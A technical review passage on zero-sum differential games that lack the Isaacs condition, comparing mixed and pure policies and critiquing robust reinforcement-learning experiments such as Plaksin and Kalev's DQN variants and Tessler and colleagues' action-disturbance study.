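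The values on all grids also share a Lipschitz constant, so they converge along some sequence of ever finer grids. Any such limit solves the equation above. Since the equation has only one solution, the upper and lower values converge to the same limit, whichever grids one uses.

In the game dx/dt = cos(u + v), which has pure values of 1 and −1, either player can make the average of the cosine zero by choosing a direction uniformly at random, whatever the opponent does. The averaged Hamiltonian is therefore zero for every gradient, so the value is V(t, x) = x, which is 0 at the start.

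*Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games without Isaacs Condition* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2014) applies the same approach to systems driven by Brownian motion, including those where the players' actions change the strength of the noise. The players' random numbers must be independent of that noise. The Hamiltonian gains a term for the noise, and the equation averages this term over both players' actions too.

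*Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs' condition* (Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues, 2015) adds private information. Before the game starts, one of several final costs is drawn at random, and each player learns only part of the result. The game still has a value in mixed strategies. Randomising also helps players hide what they know, since acting on private information can reveal it to the opponent.

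### Relaxed controls

Relaxed controls also give this value, without any random draws. A relaxed control assigns each moment a probability distribution over actions, and the state moves at the average of the rates those actions would produce. In the cosine game, a relaxed control that spreads u evenly over all directions keeps the state exactly still. Buckdahn and colleagues note that the two methods give the same value, and trace the relaxed approach to Krasovskii and Subbotin.

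A motor can execute only one command at a time, so a relaxed control is an idealisation. Switching quickly between actions can approximate it, but the switching must be unpredictable. Suppose the protagonist alternates between u = 0 and u = π every millisecond. The effects cancel against a constant v, but a disturbance that knows the schedule can choose v = −u each time, which keeps the cosine at 1. Tossing a coin to choose between 0 and π each millisecond prevents this.

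Averaging the effects of actions also fails when an action makes the state jump. In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing at random between a small jump and a large one is different from always making a jump of average size, so they include the random choice of action in the jump process. A similar problem can arise with a legged robot whose action determines how hard a foot hits the ground.

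### Redrawing actions or drawing one policy

A protagonist can randomise by drawing a new action at every step or by drawing a whole policy before the run. If the policy can be any rule, drawing it at the start is at least as powerful as drawing actions step by step. In a cosine game with 100 steps, the protagonist could draw 100 independent directions in advance and use them in order. As long as the disturbance can't see the list, the cost has the same distribution as if the protagonist had drawn each direction when needed.

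Conversely, by Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can match any single draw by redrawing. Buckdahn and colleagues describe their work as extending this theorem to differential games. Their players can use random numbers from earlier intervals, which, according to the 2015 paper, is equivalent to letting them see their own past actions or the path of the state.

The two methods can differ greatly when the protagonist draws from a short list of simple policies. Suppose it draws one direction u at the start of the cosine game and keeps it for all 100 steps. The disturbance can choose v = 0 in the first step and v = π/2 in the second, and the resulting movements reveal cos u and sin u, which determine u. It can then choose v = −u for the other 98 steps, so the expected cost is 0.98, close to the pure upper value of 1.

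A single draw works better if the disturbance must fix all its actions before the run. In the cosine game, the expected cost is then 0 whether the protagonist draws one direction or 100.

### Average cost and the cost of a single run

An objection to mixed policies is that they guarantee only an average cost. An expected cost of 0 could mean that half the runs have a cost of −1 and half have a cost of 1. Someone with a single robot may care more about the runs with a cost of 1 than about the average.

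Whether this happens depends on how the protagonist randomises. Suppose it draws a new direction u uniformly at random in each step of the cosine game, with steps of length h. The disturbance's choice of v can depend on earlier steps but not on the new u, so the direction u + v is also uniformly distributed and independent of the earlier steps. Each cosine therefore has mean 0 and variance ½. The final state x(1) is h times the sum of 1/h such cosines, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √(h/2).

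For 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.07. An exponential tail bound limits the probability of a cost above c to at most exp(−c²/h). With h = 0.01, the cost exceeds 0.3 in fewer than one run in 8,000, whatever the disturbance does, whereas no pure policy can guarantee a cost below 1.

The choice of mixture also affects the spread. A coin toss between u = 0 and u = π also has an expected cost of 0 against every v, but the disturbance can raise the standard deviation to √h, which is 0.1 for 100 steps, by choosing v = 0 at every step.

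The same reasoning applies to other games with a smooth value function. If the protagonist draws from the optimal mixture at each step, the cost so far plus the value of the current state rises on average by no more than a small discretisation error. Each step changes this total by at most a constant multiple of h, and the random changes partly cancel, so their combined spread is of order √h.

This argument fails when a single step can do great damage. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a robot fall, the robot has about a 10% chance of falling during 100 steps. More frequent draws at the same risk per draw make a fall more likely, so the designer must account for the damage a fall would do when choosing the mixture.

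A single random draw at the start can leave a wide spread of costs even if the disturbance never reacts. In the cosine game, if the protagonist keeps one random direction and v is constant, the cost is x(1) = cos(u + v). It has a standard deviation of 0.71 and exceeds 0.9 in about 14% of runs. Averaging over many robots reduces the uncertainty about their total cost, but any one robot can still have a high cost.

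A randomised policy's worst run is sometimes no worse than a pure policy's. In the one-step obstacle game, u = 1 and u = −1 are both optimal pure policies, and each has a maximum cost of 0.36. Choosing between them by a coin toss lowers the guaranteed average cost to 0.19 without raising that maximum.

### The physical cost of switching

The cosine game has no penalty for changing direction, but real motors use energy and wear when they reverse. Suppose we add a penalty of 0.0001 per radian of change. Two successive random directions differ by π/2 radians on average, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

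| Number of steps | Standard deviation of x(1) | Expected switching cost | Switching cost plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.157 | 0.20 |

Of these three, 100 steps is the best choice for an engineer who wants to keep the last column low.

Motors also take time to respond. In the version of the obstacle game with a running cost, the protagonist tosses a new coin at each step. Suppose the motor has a time constant of 50 milliseconds, meaning it closes about 63% of the gap between its output and the command in that time. If the protagonist tosses a coin every 10 milliseconds, successive commands largely cancel. The mean square of the motor's output falls from 1 to about 0.09, and the expected cost is about 0.92 even if the disturbance does nothing. A controller that always steps to the same side has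 a much lower cost, close to 0.36.

Holding each command longer gives the motor time to respond, but it also gives the disturbance time to detect which side the robot has chosen and push back. Randomising therefore helps in this game only if the motor responds faster than the disturbance.

### Training a mixed policy

One practical approach is to train a population of policies for each player. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) does this with a variant of policy space response oracles (PSRO), a 2017 method. PSRO follows the list-based scheme from the last section, but estimates the cost of each pairing from simulations and finds approximate best responses by reinforcement learning. The final controller draws one policy from its mixture at the start of each run.

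Drawing a single policy at random suits the games that Lanier and colleagues study, because the disturbance sets a hidden property of the environment, such as friction, before the run and can't react later. The same controller might reveal its policy within a few steps to a force that responds to the robot's state.

Finding an equilibrium doesn't ensure that the controller is useful. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, the disturbance hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and a robot decides whether to look for it. One cabinet is locked, and failed attempts reduce the robot's reward. At equilibrium, the disturbance often uses the locked cabinet, which makes the robot too cautious. Lanier and colleagues therefore penalise the disturbance for choosing tasks that no policy could perform well enough.

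Kamalaruban and colleagues instead sample the networks' weights by adding random noise to each gradient step. In the game with cost θ²ω² − θω, they prove that the noisy method, when started at one of the points where ordinary gradient learning can get stuck, reduces the expected value of θω within two steps. The noise may help training find a better controller, but the algorithm returns only one pair of networks and the controller they test is deterministic, so it cannot provide a mixed policy's guarantee. They say their examples are meant to show more stable training, not a better kind of solution.

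In a third approach, Hu and colleagues give each player a bonus for the entropy of its action distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. A temperature λ sets the size of the bonus. Under the protagonist's best response, the probability density of action u is proportional to exp(−H̄(u)/λ), where H̄(u) is the Hamiltonian averaged over the disturbance's actions. In their construction, the players draw new actions at fixed times and hold them in between.

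The paper requires the Isaacs condition for this modified game, but the condition holds automatically if the action sets are compact and the original Hamiltonian is continuous. The entropy terms make the averaged Hamiltonian convex in the protagonist's distribution and concave in the disturbance's, so Sion's theorem applies.

The bonus also changes the solution. In the one-step obstacle game, the protagonist's equilibrium density is proportional to exp(0.81u²/λ), which gives some probability to actions near zero that steer the robot into the obstacle. The table shows the expected cost that this mixture guarantees, excluding the bonus.

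| Temperature λ | Guaranteed expected cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 |

As λ approaches zero, the guarantee approaches the optimal 0.19. With λ = 1, the protagonist would do better not to randomise, since always stepping to one side guarantees 0.36.

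## What the learning experiments show

A designer who knows that the upper and lower values may differ can still assume they are equal and learn one cost estimate for both players, keep a separate estimate for each player, let the disturbance see the controller's action, or let both players randomise. Plaksin and Kalev compared algorithms for all four options on the same set of games.

### Five ways to learn a two-player Q-function

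The algorithms extend the deep Q-network (DQN), a single-agent method in which a neural network takes the state as input and estimates the cost of each action in a finite list. With two players, the network outputs a table of estimated costs, with a row for each u and a column for each v. Training moves each entry towards a target, the running cost of the step plus an estimate of the later cost from the next state x′. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute that estimate from the table at x′.

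IDQN, short for Isaacs's DQN, uses one table for both players. Its estimate of the later cost is halfway between the min-max and the max-min:

½ [min_u max_v Q(t + h, x′, u, v) + max_v min_u Q(t + h, x′, u, v)].

Theorem 4.1 justifies using one table for both players when the Isaacs condition holds and the steps are short. A network may still give two different values during training, and averaging them treats the players equally.

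The decomposed version, DIDQN, learns Q as a term in u plus a term in v, so the min-max and the max-min are always equal. It also needs fewer outputs than a full table, one per action instead of one per pair of actions. In the largest test game, the protagonist has 243 actions and the disturbance has 33, so DIDQN needs 276 outputs and a full table needs 8,019.

MADQN gives each player its own network, using the min-max in the controller's target and the max-min in the disturbance's. CounterDQN trains only the min-max network and lets the disturbance choose its action after seeing the controller's action u. Handling a disturbance that doesn't see u requires a second, mirror-image training run. NashDQN treats the table at each state as a matrix game and solves it for the best mixed policies. It then uses the expected cost under those policies as its estimate of the later cost.

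The table below shows what exact versions of four of these algorithms would learn for a one-step game with cost (u + v)² and actions −1, 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Estimated cost of the game | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| IDQN | ½ | Pure |
| MADQN | 1 for the protagonist, 0 for the disturbance | Pure |
| CounterDQN | 1 | Pure, but the disturbance sees u |
| NashDQN | 1 | Mixed |

IDQN's estimate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a robot can take a route with a cost of 0.6 or one that leads to this game. IDQN would choose the game because it estimates the game's cost at ½. But the disturbance can guarantee an average cost of 1 in the game by choosing −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the first route is better whether or not the players randomise. The other three algorithms would choose the first route.

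### How the comparison worked

Plaksin and Kalev tested these five algorithms and three others on eight games, with five training runs for each combination. Of the other three, 2xDDQN trains two independent Q-networks at once, the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues switches between the players every 1,000 steps, and MADDPG trains policy networks with critics that see both players' actions. Every algorithm had 50,000 time steps, but CounterDQN had to divide them between its two training runs.

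After each run, they froze the protagonist and trained new disturbances against it, using six kinds of single-agent learner with various settings. They took the highest cost that any of these disturbances reached as an estimate of the protagonist's guarantee. They then froze the disturbance and trained new protagonists against it to estimate the disturbance's guarantee in the same way. The difference between the two estimates measures exploitability.

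For pure policies in a deterministic game, any error in this measure is an underestimate, because a stronger attack might still exist. The attackers trained for only 25,000 or 50,000 steps, so they probably fell further short of the strongest attack in the harder games.

For mixed policies, the measured exploitability can also be too high, because the highest cost among several runs may be high by chance. Suppose both players choose uniformly random directions in the ten-step cosine game. This pair is a saddle point in mixed policies, so its exploitability is zero. But the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.22, so if each side's score were the most extreme of six single runs, the measured exploitability would average about 0.57. Averaging many runs for each attack before picking the highest would largely remove this error.

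### The ranking and its explanations

IDQN and DIDQN had the best results in all eight games. They performed similarly except on the inverted pendulum, where DIDQN was clearly better. MADQN was generally third. CounterDQN did worse than MADQN in every game except the pendulum and a pursuit game called HomicidalChauffeur. MADDPG had good average results in several games but varied a lot between runs. The alternating method, 2xDDQN and NashDQN did worst.

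Plaksin and Kalev attribute the failures of 2xDDQN and the alternating method to overfitting, in which an agent trained against one opponent loses its ability to resist others. This explanation fits the (u + v)² game, where the best response to a fixed push has the highest worst-case cost. The training budget may also have contributed. The alternating method used PPO, which learns only from recent data, and the 50,000 training steps were a tenth of the number Kamalaruban and colleagues used for their control tasks.

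NashDQN may have done badly because its random policies aim for a good average instead of a guarantee. The scoring rule could also have produced some of this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that solving for mixed policies gives a worse average cost. In theory, an exact mixed solution of the discrete-time game guarantees an average cost no higher than any pure policy can guarantee.

The paper concludes from CounterDQN's results that extra training steps help more than information about the opponent's action. But the experiment changed both at once, and CounterDQN's protagonist had only half of the full 50,000 steps. A fairer test would give it all of them. Its protagonist solves the same Bellman equation as MADQN's, so the main remaining difference would be the data that the disturbance generates.

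The paper attributes IDQN's advantage over MADQN to the shared Q-function, which makes learning more stable. Averaging the min-max and max-min may also help for a statistical reason. Suppose each player has ten actions, all equally good, and the estimates for the 100 action pairs have independent errors with standard deviation σ. The min-max is then typically about 0.7σ too high, and the max-min about 0.7σ too low. MADQN passes these errors back from step to step, while in IDQN they cancel on average. This benefit doesn't depend on the Isaacs condition, so IDQN's success is not by itself evidence that the game has a common value.

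### Which test games satisfy the Isaacs condition

In seven of the eight games, the dynamics are a term in u plus a term in v and the running cost contains neither action, so these games satisfy the Isaacs condition. The value theorem still doesn't cover the pendulum, because its running cost jumps when the pole falls.

In the eighth game, HalfCheetah, the protagonist controls five joints of a simulated two-legged runner and the disturbance controls the sixth. Plaksin and Kalev write its dynamics in a general form that does not separate u from v. Joint torques enter the equations of motion additively, so the game would be separable while the runner is in the air. On the ground, the contact forces depend on all the torques together, so the condition is harder to check.

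GetIntoCircle, one of the seven games, barely tests the interaction between the players. The disturbance moves a point horizontally, the protagonist moves it vertically, and the cost is the point's final distance from the origin, minus 4. Whatever the other player does, the protagonist should bring the vertical coordinate to zero and the disturbance should always push in one direction. The game therefore has a pure saddle point for any step length, and each player could learn its strategy alone.

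None of the games in the experiments is known to fail the Isaacs condition. The cosine game appears only in a proof. Plaksin and Kalev recommend MADQN for games that fail the condition, which is reasonable given the route example, but they did not test this advice.

CounterDQN might be a better choice than MADQN for the protagonist. In the (u + v)² game, MADQN chooses the disturbance as if the protagonist will cancel any push, so it rates a strong push no higher than a harmless one and may keep repeating a harmless one once exploration ends. CounterDQN's disturbance sees u and picks the most harmful reply, so the protagonist keeps getting data about its worst case. An experiment on the cosine game could compare the two methods directly, because the game's upper and lower values are known.

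### An earlier experiment with action disturbances

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues came closer to testing a game with a gap. They trained deterministic policies for the probabilistic model, which always has a pure saddle point (their Proposition 1), and for the noisy model, which can lack one (Proposition 4).

The experiments on a simulated one-legged hopper varied the disturbance's strength α from 0.01 to 0.2, the number of protagonist updates per disturbance update from 2 to 20, and the kind of exploration noise, with three kinds tried. Each setting was trained with five random seeds, and each final policy was tested for 100 episodes. In the probabilistic model, performance was best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and fell on either side. In the noisy model, results were often competitive, but small changes in the settings could change them drastically.

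These results don't show that a missing saddle point caused the erratic behaviour, because the test doesn't measure the game's cost. Tessler and colleagues removed the disturbance and changed the robot's mass, so a policy with a poor guarantee could score well, or the reverse. They also didn't check whether the hopper's game has a gap. As the obstacle game showed, gradient learning can settle or circle whether or not a game has a saddle point.

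Another of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit comes from how the data are collected. They let the protagonist act alone during training but kept the robust objective. This preserved most of the improvement in the noisy model, but in the probabilistic model the disturbance had to act too. The disturbance also provided useful exploration in the probabilistic model, since training without added noise still beat the non-robust baseline.

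### Reversing the update ratio

Tessler and colleagues normally gave the protagonist several updates for each update of the disturbance. The protagonist then adapts to a slowly changing disturbance, which approximates the max-min order when the objective is written as a cost. They also tried giving the disturbance more updates than the protagonist. They expected this to make no difference in the probabilistic model, where the max-min and min-max values are equal, and to worsen performance in the noisy model. But training the disturbance more made performance worse, which contradicts the prediction for the probabilistic model.

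The prediction itself is doubtful, because it treats the value of the game as a measure of the controller's quality. For example, in the (u + v)² game, training in the min-max order should find u = 0, the action with the best guarantee, whereas training in the max-min order can end with u = −1, which has the worst guarantee. In theory, reversing the ratio should therefore make the controller more robust in a game with a gap.

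They offer two explanations for the result. One is that the protagonist had fewer updates in the reversed version, because both versions trained for the same number of steps. Reversing a 10-to-1 ratio gives the protagonist a tenth as many updates. This alone could explain the difference, and training the reversed version ten times as long would test whether it does.

The other explanation is that a faster-learning disturbance drives training towards a suboptimal solution. Two recent papers support the general idea that a strong disturbance can impair learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* compares three disturbances on a simulated walker, with five seeds each. Returns were highest when the disturbance attacked less in risky states, such as when the walker was close to falling. Attacking more in those states destabilised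 training.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the attack in each state so that the protagonist can still recover a chosen fraction of the reward that the worst attack would take away. For intermediate fractions, the resulting policies were robust to a wider range of attacks than policies trained against attacks of a fixed strength. Neither result has to be explained by a missing saddle point, because a robot that keeps falling gets little useful data whether or not the game has a saddle point.

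On the inverted pendulum, the robust policy of Tessler and colleagues did worse than the ordinary one in the probabilistic model. They suggested that the disturbance was too strong, or that the settings they had chosen for the hopper did not suit the pendulum. Kamalaruban and colleagues later got good results on the pendulum with α = 0.1, so a disturbance of that strength need not prevent learning. But they used the noisy model and tuned the exploration noise separately for each task, so their result is also consistent with the hopper settings having been the problem.

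In the learning experiments, noisy training performed about as well without a disturbance as with one. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the noise in the training updates. The experiments therefore do not show that mixed policies were necessary.

### Measuring convergence in recent work

Researchers still do not always measure exploitability. *DiffFP* (2025), which applies fictitious play to continuous control, notes that earlier work on training against past opponents did not report it. It also warns that a limited budget ends the training of each best response early, which fills the pool of opponents with undertrained policies.

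*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses cross-play, a measure that takes less computation. Cross-play tests saved controllers against saved adversaries from different rounds and training methods, with five standard wind episodes for each pair. The paper treats a plateau in performance as a sign of convergence and concludes that self-play, one of its training methods, appears to have converged with the adversary dominating.

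Training can cycle even when the plotted cost stays flat. In the obstacle game's best-response cycle, every round ends at a cost of 0.36, so a plot of each round's controller against the same round's disturbance is flat. Averaging each controller's cost over all the saved disturbances doesn't reveal the cycle either, because both controllers average 0.18. The cycle appears only in the full table of pairings, where the cost alternates between 0.36 and 0. Even that table covers only the saved opponents, so it can omit a more harmful disturbance that training never found.

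The paper on risk sensitivity trains a new disturbance against each frozen controller, again with five seeds. This is a better test of the controller's guarantee, but without a matching test of the disturbance, it can't show whether the remaining weakness comes from poor training or from a gap in the game.

The finite-game theorem that the same paper cites does not cover its robots' continuous actions. Tessler and colleagues cite a more suitable 1970 result by Maitra and Parthasarathy, which extends Shapley's theorem to continuous actions under certain conditions, although their own version still assumes finitely many states. Like the finite-game theorem, the 1970 result guarantees a value only in mixed policies.

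Both theorems also apply only to zero-sum games. The risk-sensitive method adds a penalty to the disturbance's reward without a matching gain for the protagonist, so the game used in training is no longer zero-sum. The min-max equality that the paper states for the original game does not carry over to this one.

### A guarantee for every run or a lower average

Plaksin and Kalev argue that expensive or safety-critical systems need pure policies, because a mixed policy bounds the cost only on average. A pure policy that achieves the upper value keeps the cost of every run at or below that value, even without a saddle point and even if the disturbance learns the policy. This guarantee assumes that the model includes every source of randomness. If the robot has unmodeled sensor noise, for example, the cost of a pure policy also varies from run to run.

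Supporters of mixed policies point out that a pure equilibrium may not exist and that randomising can lower the guaranteed average. Lanier and colleagues therefore use a mixed policy in the final controller, whereas Kamalaruban and colleagues use the idea only to stabilise training.

Minimizing the average penalty and limiting the penalty on every run can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot can slow down near an obstacle, for a fixed penalty of 0.5, or pass it at full speed on the left or the right. The disturbance secretly blocks one side. The penalty for passing is 0 on the open side and 0.8 on the blocked side. Slowing down is the best pure policy. A coin toss between the two sides lowers the average penalty to 0.4, but half the runs receive 0.8. The owner of a large fleet might prefer the coin toss, while someone who must keep the penalty below 0.6 on every run has to slow down.

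However, a limit on individual runs doesn't always favour a pure policy. In the one-step obstacle game with α = 0.1, suppose any cost above 0.3 counts as a failure. A disturbance that knows the robot's pure policy can cause a failure every time. If the robot instead chooses between u = 1 and u = −1 by a coin toss that the disturbance can't see, no push causes a failure for both choices, so at most half the runs fail.

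Mixed policies also take more simulator runs to test. In a deterministic simulator, one run gives the exact cost of a pure policy against a given disturbance. With the coin toss in the obstacle game, the cost against a full push to one side is 0 or 0.36, depending on the toss. Estimating the average cost to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 1,250 runs for that one disturbance. Running the simulator once for each possible toss would avoid this here, but the number of combinations doubles with every further toss, so averaging over random runs becomes the practical option.

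The protagonist gains nothing by randomising if the cost is convex in its action, and very little if the Isaacs condition holds and the control steps are short, so in many games the designer does not have to choose between the two goals. The choice matters most when costs build up at every step and the protagonist does well by moving in either of two directions but badly by moving between them.
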